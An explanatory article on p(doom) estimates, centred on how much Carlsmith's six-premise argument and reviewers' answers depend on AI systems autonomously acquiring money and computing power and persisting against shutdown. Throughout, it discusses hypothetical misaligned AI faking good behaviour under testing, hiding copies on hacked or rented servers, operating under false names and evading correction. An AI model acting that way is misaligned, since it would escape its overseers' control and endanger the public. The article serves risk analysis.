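# How p(doom) estimates weigh autonomous resource acquisition by AI

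## Step-by-step estimates and how to measure the weight of one step

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The term began on internet forums about rationality and AI, and became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. By September 2026 it had reached lawmakers and investors. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI labs of gambling with people's lives.

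Some people state their p(doom) as one overall judgement, while others break the catastrophe into steps, assign each a probability and multiply them. The step-by-step method lets readers see where the number comes from and examine how much of it depends on any one step. Many of these arguments include a step in which AI systems gain money, computing power and a lasting foothold that nobody gave them. Weighing this step requires careful definitions, because published estimates differ in what the total refers to and in where the step begins and ends.

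### What "doom" refers to

Axios called "doom" a catch-all for paths ranging from people using AI as a weapon to AI systems escaping human control. The outcomes vary as much as the paths. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked AI researchers in a single question about extinction and severe disempowerment, meaning that nearly all humans permanently lose control over what happens to them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats the survey's results and compares them with answers from a Harvard audience. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute had skeptics and people concerned about AI work on the same questions, one of which covered a much wider class of harms.

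| Who | Outcome | By when | Probability | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | Human extinction | No date reported | 10–20% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | No date reported | 25% | Axios |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date in the question | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
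| Skeptics and concerned forecasters | Major population decline, very low well-being, or extinction | Within 1,000 years | Medians 30% and 40% | *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* |

Ranking these people by their percentages would be a mistake because the percentages cover different outcomes. Amodei's 25% covers a vaguer and probably broader outcome than Hubinger's 10%, so Amodei might well consider extinction less likely than Hubinger does. For any one person, extinction cannot be more likely than "extinction or severe disempowerment", which includes it. Mass death could be more or less likely than that combined outcome, because a war with AI-designed weapons could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the survivors in charge of their own affairs, while an AI takeover could leave nearly everyone alive but no human in charge of anything.

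In the adversarial collaboration, the gap between the skeptics and the concerned depended on which outcome they were estimating. They were roughly 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe by 2100, but 10 points apart on a wider class of harms over a thousand years, for which the skeptics' median was 30%. Many of the skeptics evidently thought AI could be harmful but doubted that it would cause an existential catastrophe this century.

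A figure's meaning depends on its dates and conditions. A 10% chance within ten years is a darker forecast than a 10% chance ever, because the second figure already includes the first ten years. Conditions are easier to overlook. The Harvard organisers added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" to the researchers' question, and their audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. That audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, which probably explains a good part of the difference. Still, the chance of catastrophe if nobody impedes AI development differs from the chance after counting everything people will do to prevent it.

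The choice of average affects the result. The mean of the researchers' answers is three times the median because a minority gave very large numbers.

Philosophers mostly prefer the term "existential catastrophe", which is broader than extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves argues against simply equating the two, partly because humanity will eventually die out anyway. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, follows Toby Ord in counting any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. Under that definition, permanent disempowerment is not automatically a catastrophe, so the probability that it is one has to be estimated separately. For example, someone could believe that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity but deny that this would be a catastrophe, because they expect those systems to build a good future.

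### Multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities

A decomposition lists events E₁ to Eₙ that would together bring about the catastrophe D. For each event the forecaster gives a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. The total is the product:

P(D) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × … × P(Eₙ | E₁, …, Eₙ₋₁)

The best-known step-by-step estimate is Carlsmith's chain of six premises about misaligned AI. Engineers have long used similar chains to assess nuclear plants, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies their method to AI, tracing causal chains forward and backward along each pathway to harm.

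Forecasters can go wrong by estimating a step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. For example, an AI system that has already evaded its developers' monitoring is more likely than an average system to rent servers under a false name. A forecaster who uses the average system's probability for the second step will get a total that is too low. Carlsmith lists this among the known biases of many-step arguments, along with a reluctance to give any premise a very high probability. The effect of that reluctance grows with the number of steps. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, even if every step is in fact nearly certain. Carlsmith replies that a short argument biases the estimate upward, since it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

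Multiplying the probabilities of the premises also leaves out catastrophes that can happen even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith therefore describes such estimates as lower bounds, even for catastrophes that power-seeking AI causes before the chosen date.

### The step itself

Autonomous resource acquisition means that an AI system gains money, computing power or other means of action that no person authorised it to have. Persistence means that an AI system continues to run even though its developers or the authorities want it stopped. Each helps the other. For example, money pays for servers, and copies on many servers are hard to switch off. But either can happen without the other. A system could steal a large sum and be shut down the same day, or run for years on a forgotten university machine without gaining any more resources.

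*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats "autonomously earning or seizing financial and computing resources" as a separate capability, alongside persuasion, cyber attacks and evading oversight. It makes sense to include "earning" because Carlsmith lists investing and selling services, as well as theft, among the ways an AI system could get money, and buying and renting, as well as hacking, among the ways it could get computing power. The acquisition is autonomous if no human has authorised it, even if the method looks like ordinary business. If a criminal orders an AI agent to steal, the criminal has authorised the theft, so the case is misuse by a human.

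Autonomous replication, in which a system sets up and pays for working copies of itself without human help, combines several of these abilities. *RepliBench*, a set of tests for AI agents, divides it into obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), installing copies on other computers, and staying there for long periods.

"Persistence" has at least two other uses in this literature. *RepliBench* uses it to mean surviving on a computer for a long time, whether or not anyone is trying to remove the system. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, cite a scale that measures persistence by how hard it is to interrupt the consequences of a loss of control. An AI system that wrecked a power grid and then went offline for good could score high on that scale.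 The definition above is close to that of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which describes systems that continue to operate despite attempts to shut them down.

Three neighbouring ideas need to stay outside the step.

Misaligned power-seeking means that an AI system tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. Uuk and colleagues explain the term using the well-known idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off or obstructed, so an AI agent that pursues its goal strongly enough will probably seek all of these. This describes the tendency reasonably well, but it uses one term for trying to gain power, acquiring money and avoiding shutdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates capability, propensity and the deployment environment, and says a loss of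 control would need all three. Carlsmith likewise warns that an AI that seeks power is far from certain to get and keep it, especially on a large scale. A step-by-step estimate should therefore give one probability that the AI makes the attempt and another that the attempt succeeds if made.

People also knowingly give AI systems resources and authority. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions permission to execute code, open accounts online and initiate financial transactions. A purchasing agent that spends its company's cloud budget as instructed is not acquiring resources autonomously, but it is if it diverts part of that budget to a server the company does not know about. The distinction is unclear in practice, because broad permissions make it hard to tell what nobody authorised, and because a system can use the power people gave it to gain power they did not. In the extreme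 case, which the literature calls passive loss of control, people delegate so many decisions that oversight stops working even though no system resisted it. Uuk and colleagues leave that path out of their assessment of the evidence.

**Final disempowerment.** An AI system with stolen money and hidden copies does not yet control humanity. Carlsmith considers a case in which a misaligned system has made so many backups that humans could destroy them all only by something like shutting down the internet. Even then, humans and AI might end up sharing power, although Carlsmith doubts this would be stable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption would cause that loss on its own.

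### Four measures of weight

Nuclear engineers faced the problem of weighing one step long ago, when they asked which valve or pump matters most to the risk of an accident. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), writing for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defined separate measures for how much improving a safety feature could lower the risk and how much the existing feature keeps the risk from rising. The NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* later observed that different measures give different insights about the same component. The same is true of steps in an argument about AI. Below, S is the step, p is its probability given the earlier steps, and D is the catastrophe.

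**Log share.** In a strict chain, one in which the catastrophe happens only if every step happens, the total is a product, and logarithms turn products into sums. The part of the total's smallness that S accounts for is therefore

log share of S = log p ÷ log P(D)

The log shares of all the steps add up to 100%, whatever the base of the logarithm. A high share is easy to misread because it marks the step the forecaster doubts most, which lowers the estimate most. A step the forecaster considers certain has a share of zero, however dangerous it is. The shares also have to be read alongside the total estimate, because in a 90% estimate all the steps together account for a reduction of only 10 percentage points from certainty.

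If a step S that now has probability p became certain and the other conditional probabilities stayed the same, a strict chain's total would rise by a factor of 1/p. Making a 25% step certain could quadruple the estimate, while doing the same for an 80% step could add only a quarter to it. Engineers call the general form risk achievement worth. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022) defines it as the risk with a feature assumed to fail, divided by the present risk, which here is P(D | S) ÷ P(D). Within one chain, this factor and the log share rank the steps in the same order because both depend only on p. The log share is more useful for comparing chains with different totals.

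When an estimate merges steps, both measures can give only an upper limit on the weight of each step without further assumptions. If someone gives 40% to "AI systems try to gain power and succeed", the probability of success given an attempt must be at least 40%, because multiplying it by the probability of an attempt gives 40%. Its 1/p is therefore at most 2.5, and its log share is at most that of the merged step.

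**Share passing through the step.** This is the probability that S occurred, given that the catastrophe occurred:

P(S | D) = P(S and D) ÷ P(D)

Its counterpart in engineering is the Fussell–Vesely importance, which *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) describes as the probability that a component's failure contributed to a system failure, given that the system failed. It sounds like the very thing one would want to know about autonomous resource acquisition. A strict chain cannot supply it. In a strict chain D occurs only when every step has occurred, so P(S | D) is 100% for S, and also for each of the other steps, down to the most trivial. The 100% follows from the way the author set up the argument, and it carries no information about routes to catastrophe that avoid S. To learn about those, a forecaster has to add a branch:

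P(D) = P(S) × P(D | S) + P(not S) × P(D | not S)

A chain leaves the last product out.

The **value of information** of a question is how much a forecaster expects their estimate to move when they learn the answer. It depends on how far each possible answer would shift the estimate and how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is, so an important question with an obvious answer has a low value. A question whose answer would change someone's estimate is called a crux. Good cruxes are hard to find. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the best short-term cruxes would be expected to close about 1 point of the 20-point gap between the skeptics and the concerned.

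### An invented example

Let S be the event that AI systems gain substantial resources and a lasting foothold without authorization. In a made-up example, a forecaster gives S a probability of 20%. The forecaster puts the probability of doom at 30% if S happens and 5% if it doesn't, since doom could still come from misuse, war or power that people handed over to AI.

The branch that includes S contributes 20% × 30% = 6 percentage points to the forecaster's p(doom), and the branch without S contributes 80% × 5% = 4 points. The total is 10%, and 60% of that comes from the branch that includes S.

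A colleague who wrote down only the chain "S, then doom" would report 6%, all of it through S. S would have a log share of log 0.20 ÷ log 0.06, about 57%, and making S certain would multiply the total by 5, from 6% to 30%. In the full estimate, making S certain raises the total from 10% to 30%, a factor of only 3. The formula 1/p therefore overstates how much making S certain would multiply the total whenever other routes to doom exist.

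Although 60% of the risk passed through S, ruling S out would only halve the total, to 5%. The 20% of worlds in which S would have happened would still have a 5% chance of doom, which adds back one percentage point. Epidemiologists make the same subtraction when they work out what fraction of a disease is attributable to smoking. The 5% figure assumes that worlds in which someone has blocked S are otherwise like worlds in which S was never going to happen. They may well be worse, because systems that would have seized resources are presumably misaligned and capable, and could do harm by other means. If the probability of doom in those blocked worlds were 15% instead of 5%, ruling S out would leave a risk of 20% × 15% + 80% × 5% = 7%.

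The share passing through S can also overstate how much S matters. If we change one number in the example so that doom has a probability of 30% with or without S, the total is 30%, and 20% of that total still passes through S because S happens in 20% of all worlds. But preventing S would not lower the probability of doom.

With the original numbers, learning that S had happened would raise the forecaster's estimate from 10% to 30%, and learning that it never would happen would lower it from 10% to 5%. The larger change is also the less likely one. Nobody can know today whether S will happen, so the forecaster would have to use something observable, such as whether an AI agent can keep itself funded and running for a month in a test. The result would be only partial evidence about S, so it would usually change the estimate by less.

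## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that wanted to publish its reasons for worrying about AI so that outsiders could check them. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), the forum post that released the report, he called its views personal, rough and unstable, and distinguished them from the foundation's. In April 2021 he estimated a chance of about 5% that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe.

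### The six premises

He reached the 5% by multiplying six probabilities. The last two columns below are arithmetic on his numbers.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build "APS" systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 14.5% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 7.5% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 30.9% |
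| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 14.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% | 30.9% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 1.7% |

APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system is advanced if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as hacking, scientific research, business strategy or persuasion. It plans if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. It is strategically aware if it can use that model to predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans but isn't strategically aware, because its model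 covers only the game and can't be used to predict the effects of having more computing power.

Carlsmith spends little time on premise 1, basing his 65% on his own sense of AI progress and on forecasts available in 2021, including a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that gave a probability of over 65% to "transformative" AI by 2070. His main reason for premise 2 is that APS systems would be useful. People want machines that can run companies and win campaigns, which seems to require planning with a broad understanding of the world. He leaves a 20% chance that the premise is false because collections of narrow systems might do the same jobs, and because people have often guessed wrong about which abilities a machine will need for a task.

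Premise 3 concerns alignment, but its standard is lower than perfection. A system only has to avoid seeking power in unintended ways in the situations it actually encounters, whatever it might have done in others. Even this could be hard, because developers steer systems using stand-ins for what they want, such as human ratings, and a capable system can score well by hiding what it did. Developers also tend to find systems by selecting for good behaviour, which doesn't show what objective produced it.

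But premise 3 also requires the misaligned systems to look good enough to deploy, and Carlsmith was unsure how common that would be. Ordinary testing should catch many of them. To fake good behaviour, a system needs goals that extend beyond the test, something to gain from deployment, and enough skill to avoid detection. He gave the premise a 40% probability.

For premise 4, he imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees far cleverer than humans, who will design vaccines and win elections for anyone who rewards them with food and entertainment. Some people would use the chimpanzees despite the danger, and their rivals would then feel they had to do the same. He expects similar pressure with AI, so he gives premise 4 a 65% chance if the earlier premises hold. He leaves the other 35% because smaller incidents might prompt people to act in time, the systems' abilities might be limited, and everyone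 has a strong incentive to avoid a trillion-dollar accident. For comparison, he puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion and Chernobyl at about $770 billion.

Carlsmith gives premise 5 only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is still far from the end of human control. He didn't go lower because, by the time the damage was that great, people would already have failed to act on several warnings. He puts premise 6 at 95% and admits that he hasn't thought about it much.

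### Where resource acquisition fits

Carlsmith treats money and computing power as forms of power, which he defines roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Resource acquisition is therefore part of two of the six premises rather than having its own. These are premise 4, where AI systems seek power and do great damage, and premise 5, where they get enough power to disempower humanity.

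Carlsmith illustrates how the tendency can arise without anyone asking for it with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek. The training rewarded hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them. Neither team got rewards for touching the blocks and ramps in the room, which were the resources in this setting, but both learned to take control of them, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them. This is weak evidence about real money and servers, because the setting was very simple, it is unclear how much planning the players did, and the trainers weren't trying to discourage the behaviour.

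A system with a ten-year objective also has more reason to acquire resources than one whose objective covers only the next hour, because it has time to acquire them and then use them. Carlsmith thinks short-term objectives might well help reduce the risk, but he expects people to want AI systems for long projects.

He also argues that whether an agent seeks power depends on how easy power is to get. Most people never try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Similarly, an AI system that leaves money alone while theft is difficult might steal it once theft is easy. This makes it harder to estimate separately whether an AI will try to gain resources and whether it will succeed, because a good chance of success is a reason to try. If weak systems rarely try, that may be poor evidence of how strong ones will behave.

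Carlsmith allows that training could produce systems that never consider such plans, even when the plans would serve their objectives. He thinks this would be hard to achieve in a system that understands the world well enough to see that the plans would work. He also says this part of the argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

Premise 4's trillion-dollar threshold measures damage, which is a poor guide to how much an AI system has acquired. For example, a system could black out half a continent while fighting its operators for control of the power grid, and gain nothing. Another could make a fortune selling good software under a false name and harm hardly anyone. The second system would have acquired resources autonomously, but on a strict reading it wouldn't satisfy premise 4 until it did serious damage. Carlsmith says that an AI system could gain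 power mainly by peaceful means, through selling valuable goods and services.

### What would help an AI gain power, and what would limit it

Carlsmith lists eleven factors that could help an AI system get and keep power, partly to show how many obstacles it could face.

**Computing power** would let a system run more copies of itself, run faster, or train new AI systems. But in an economy that depends on AI, many others will want the same chips. Making its own chips would require a factory costing billions of dollars, so renting or stealing computing power looks far more realistic for a newly escaped system.

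**Money** pays for almost everything else. How much a system could get depends on where it starts, what it can do, and who is competing with it or trying to stop it. Money is the vaguest of Carlsmith's limits because it doesn't distinguish a system that can cover its monthly server bill from one that can buy a company, a difference that greatly affects the chance of disempowerment.

Hacking would make it easier for an AI system to steal money, information and computing power, and to take over automated equipment. Its success would depend on how its skill compares with the defences of its own time, which will probably also use AI. Even if a system could break into most of the computers of 2021, those of 2040 might be much harder for it to break into.

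**Secrecy** matters because people who notice a power-seeking system will try to stop it. Governments, banks, laboratories and the owners of large computing clusters are likely to be watching. A system could work where monitoring is thin, hide behind a shell company or impersonate a person. But large-scale research and manufacturing need buildings and equipment that are hard to hide, so a system that stays small to avoid notice may struggle to gain the resources it needs to disempower anyone. Carlsmith adds that AI systems might eventually be able to operate openly, perhaps with support from some humans. Secrecy would then matter most before they were strong enough to do that.

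**Automated infrastructure**, such as factories, drones and power grids that run without workers, would be easier for an AI system to control than anything that depends on human labour. How much this would help the system depends on how much people have automated by then. General-purpose robots and flexible automated manufacturing would matter most because the system could use them to build many other things. Without them, it would have to pay, persuade, deceive or threaten people to do physical work, and any of those people could report it.

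Several of the remaining factors are subject to the same material limits. To improve its own abilities, a system might need large amounts of computing power and data, especially if its original training was expensive. Developing new technology can require laboratories and slow physical experiments. Copies of one system might coordinate better than human groups do. A system could also use social influence to weaken the institutions that might otherwise stop it. Weapons and other means of destruction matter mostly later, when a system that already has resources uses them to coerce or kill.

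An AI system that outperforms the best individual experts could still lose to large organisations equipped with good technology, including AI systems that do what people want. Carlsmith calls the discussion speculative and gives no probability for any of the eleven factors. They help explain why his probability for premise 5 is well below certainty, but we can't tell from them how much of his doubt is about AI gaining resources and how much is about AI using them to disempower humanity.

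### Correction

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice an AI system seeking power and prevent it from getting or keeping that power. In his example of an easy correction, a lab notices that its system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. In his example of a hard one, a system has hacked into computers around the world and copied itself onto an unknown number of them.

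The system with the wallet still runs on machines its developers control. Nobody knows how many copies of the copied system exist, so nobody can be sure they have removed the last one. Its persistence makes it hard to correct, whether or not it has money.

Carlsmith thinks correction may well be enough to avert catastrophe. Weaker systems will probably make clumsy attempts to seek power at first, and these "warning shots" would give people time to respond. They could recall products, pass laws or, after a frightening enough incident, ban certain kinds of system worldwide. He points out that the United States and other countries cut back on nuclear power after well-known accidents, and that people have largely avoided cloning humans.

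However, this could fail in several ways. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts people would notice, so incidents could become rarer even if the underlying problem remained. A period without incidents could therefore mean either that developers have fixed the problem or that the systems have learned to wait. Careful developers may also fall behind careless ones if safety measures make their systems slower or less capable.

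Carlsmith compares the situation with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but more than 30 years later the problem was still getting worse. He acknowledges many differences. For example, harm from AI could be much more immediate and easier to trace to its source.

A sudden jump in AI capabilities would leave less time for correction, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't require one. Capabilities and damage could rise together gradually while the technical problem remained unsolved.

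Premise 5 counts the power of all misaligned systems together, so the argument doesn't require a single AI system that dominates the world. No single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees have little say in what happens to them. Similarly, thousands of misaligned systems could each hold a modest amount of money and a few servers, and people who had shut down most of them would still have to deal with the rest. Evidence about how much one AI system could gain on its own therefore bears on only part of premise 5.

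### How much of the 5% depends on this step

The log share of premise 5 is

log 0.40 ÷ log 0.0514 ≈ 31%

so the doubt about whether power-seeking would grow into disempowerment accounts for just under a third of the total's smallness. Premise 3, about the difficulty of alignment, accounts for just as much. If premise 5 were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same, the total would rise from about 5% to about 13%.

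Premises 4 and 5 have a combined probability of 65% × 40% = 26% and account for about 45% of the logarithm of the total estimate. Making both certain would raise the total only to about 20%, because Carlsmith gives a 21% chance that people will be able to build APS systems, have strong incentives to do so, and find the safe ones much harder to build. In his argument, these three conditions come before any AI system tries to gain anything.

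These figures are upper limits on the weight of resource acquisition, because both premises also require other things. Premise 4 requires that AI systems seek power and do enormous damage in the process, after people have failed to respond adequately to earlier incidents. Premise 5 requires that the systems turn what they gain into permanent control over nearly everyone.

Invented numbers can show how much difference this makes. Suppose that, once premise 4 has happened, AI systems have an 80% chance of gaining resources and a foothold that people can't take away, and a 50% chance of disempowering humanity if they do. Multiplying the two gives Carlsmith's 40%. Resource acquisition has a log share of only 7.5%, and making it certain would raise the total from 5.1% to 6.4%. Swapping the two numbers leaves the 40% unchanged, but resource acquisition's log share becomes 23%, and making acquisition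 certain would raise the total to 10.3%.

The answer also depends on the size of the foothold. AI systems that have done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power have probably gained some money or computing power already, so a modest foothold falls mostly under premise 4, and one that nobody can remove mostly under premise 5.

Some of the ways premise 5 could come true might need little unauthorised acquisition. Carlsmith describes misaligned systems that behave well long after deployment because open power-seeking isn't yet worth the risk. If people had meanwhile put such systems in charge of much of the economy, the systems could simply refuse to give that power back. This would be persistence, but the systems would have received most of their resources with human permission.

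### The lower bound and his later figures

Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound because it omits some catastrophes that power-seeking AI could cause by 2070. A system might escape even though nobody found it attractive to deploy. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or systems that fall short of the APS definition might still seek power. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. The escape case is the most relevant to resource acquisition, since a system that nobody chose to deploy would start with few resources and have to gain most of them itself. The 5% also excludes catastrophes that don't involve misaligned power-seeking, such as those in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

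Carlsmith warns against putting much weight on the exact number. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind. He also worried that he was telling a very specific story about the future, and that he mostly discussed it with people who were already concerned.

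In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his estimate to over 10%, but he gave no new probabilities for the six premises. Earlier arrival of APS systems can't explain the whole change, because making premise 1 certain would raise the original total to only 7.9%. If the total rose to exactly 10% entirely because of premise 5, that premise would have gone from 40% to 78%, and its log share would have fallen from 31% to 11%. If premise 5 instead stayed at 40%, its log share would have risen to 40%. We therefore can't tell from the new total whether he had become more worried about AI systems gaining power or about something earlier in the chain.

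In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), written when he was about to start work on the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, Carlsmith later gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building would destroy humanity's entire future. This estimate has no end date and isn't limited to power-seeking AI, so it isn't directly comparable with the 5%. He did write that working through the most promising safety plan he knew of had made him more pessimistic. The plan amounts to getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem for us.

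The weight of resource acquisition can also change without any new evidence about it. Someone who now considers premises 1 and 2 settled but accepts the rest of the 2021 numbers would get a total of 9.9%. The combined log share of premises 4 and 5 would then rise from 45% to 58%, because less of the remaining doubt would be about whether people will build such systems.

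## What reviewers and superforecasters answered on the same six premises

At least 33 people besides Carlsmith have given probabilities for his six premises, so we can check whether he is unusual in placing so much of his doubt on premises 4 and 5. In those premises, AI systems seek power, cause over a trillion dollars of damage and then disempower humanity.

Open Philanthropy collected the answers in two exercises. For the first, it asked for written reviews of the report, and Carlsmith replied to some of them. Twelve reviewers let him publish their answers. Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares work on AI risk or forecasting it, and Leopold Aschenbrenner described himself as less steeped in the debate. A software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer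 scientist stayed anonymous. The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked only for "a loose sense" of how likely each premise was, so a reviewer's 50% may mean little more than that the premise could go either way.

For the second exercise, Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to give almost the same survey to superforecasters, generalists with a record of answering short-range questions accurately. Twenty-one of them answered alone in September 2022. They then debated the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and gave final answers in May 2023.

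### The reviewers' numbers

The "both" column below multiplies the reviewers' answers to premises 4 and 5, and the last column uses those answers to calculate the two premises' combined log share. Wallace gave no figure for premise 6, so his share uses the other five. Kokotajlo's share uses the product of his six answers, 44%, which is well below his overall estimate of 65%.

| Reviewer | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Both | Overall, by 2070 | Log share of 4 and 5 |
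|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | – | – | – | Over 77% | – |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 65% | 19% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 30% | 27% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 12% | 42% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% | 9% | 38% |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5% | 45% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 3.5% | 48% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% | 2% | 8% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 10% | 90% | 9% | 2% | 64% |
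| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 0.5% | 39% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 0.4% | 34% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 1% | Under 0.001% | – |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.00002% | 42% |

The reviewers' median answers on these two premises are close to Carlsmith's, at 65% for premise 4 and 50% for premise 5. But their median overall estimate is just under 3%, because several of them doubted the earlier premises more than he did. Wallace gave a 10% chance that people will be able to build APS systems affordably by 2070, Aschenbrenner 25% and Garfinkel 30%. Wallace's overall estimate is lower than Carlsmith's even though he thinks misaligned systems, once built, are much more likely to take control than Carlsmith does.

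The answers to premise 5 range from far below 1% to 95%, but some of that spread comes from people applying the same doubt to different premises. The software engineer and Aschenbrenner both expect people to react to early trouble and contain it. The engineer expects this to happen before the damage reaches a trillion dollars, and so gives 10% for premise 4 and 90% for premise 5. Aschenbrenner expects it to happen afterwards, and gives 65% and 20%. Multiplying the two premises gives 9% for the engineer and 13% for Aschenbrenner. Nanda suggested making warning shots a separate premise, which would have made it easier to see who was relying on them.

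### Whether people could take the resources back

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, halves Carlsmith's probability for premise 5, and many of his reasons are about resources. He expects rival states, companies and other AI systems to keep a misaligned system in check, much as they now constrain China and Amazon. To take over, the system would need a large fraction of the world's computing power, but a navy could block further shipments of chips, and missiles could destroy the chips and data centres it already had. It would have to hack infrastructure or armies to control them, and by then specialised AI systems would be defending them. He also considers modern societies too cautious about technology, citing the suspension of a Covid vaccine during the pandemic over very rare side effects.

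Carlsmith replies that training a system takes much more computing power than running it, so a system that already exists could be dangerous with a small share of the world's computing power. It could buy access to computers, hack into them or persuade someone to provide them, and then improve its software to need less computing power. The people able to cut it off might not realise what was happening, or might judge the losses from intervening too great. He agrees that good cyber defences would help greatly, but points out that an AI system can also gain power by trading with people, deceiving them or threatening them.

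He isn't reassured by rivalry among AI systems either, since premise 5 doesn't require a single dominant system. Humans lose control if they can no longer compete with any of the rivals. People might use military strength and control of computing power to stay in charge, but he expects this to be temporary unless they also learn to build competitive AI systems that don't seek power.

Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner disagree most clearly about whether people would reverse an AI's smaller power grabs. Carlsmith suspects Aschenbrenner of assuming that people will undo every one short of a world takeover. Carlsmith can imagine a system that hacks its way out, copies itself onto the internet, and works in secret to make money and improve itself. People might never get rid of it, and it would become one of many problems the world is dealing with.

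This is autonomous resource acquisition and persistence in almost exactly the sense used here. Aschenbrenner's blockade would work well against a system that needed ten data centres but badly against one that needed ten rented servers. Tests showing that AI agents could keep themselves running on rented servers would weaken his case that correction would be easy. He could still ask how a system on rented servers would come to control the world, and most of his argument is about that later stage.

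Kokotajlo gives premise 5 a probability of 95%, mainly because he doesn't expect warnings to prompt an adequate response. He thinks much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, and that suitable ones might never come, for many possible reasons. Carlsmith raised a similar problem in his reply to Aschenbrenner. To provide such a warning, an AI system would have to be capable enough to frighten governments into stopping a very profitable industry, yet too weak to succeed at what it was trying to do, and few systems may fall in that range. Kokotajlo also doubts that governments would do enough if they did get such a warning. Better evidence that AI can acquire resources would hardly change his overall estimate, since he already considers the later steps close to certain.

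### When people hand over the power

Levinstein, who gave premise 5 a probability of 50%, wanted Carlsmith to pay more attention to the possibility that people would voluntarily give AI systems power. He also mentioned several factors that could help humans, including advantages other than intelligence and the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems.

His point about voluntary transfers makes premise 5 harder to interpret. Suppose that two-fifths of his 50% came from cases in which people had already given the AI systems all the power the systems needed. This fraction is invented, but with his other answers, such cases would contribute between 4 and 5 percentage points to his total, nearly as much as Carlsmith's whole estimate. Stopping AI systems from stealing money or renting servers under false names would not reduce that part of the risk.

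The two routes also overlap. Carlsmith has since described loss of control as a spectrum, from systems that seize nearly all their power to systems that people voluntarily give most of it. Many cases would fall in between, because a system that does most of a laboratory's security work is in a good position to sabotage that security. An estimate that treats handed-over power and seized power as unrelated branches would not account for this overlap.

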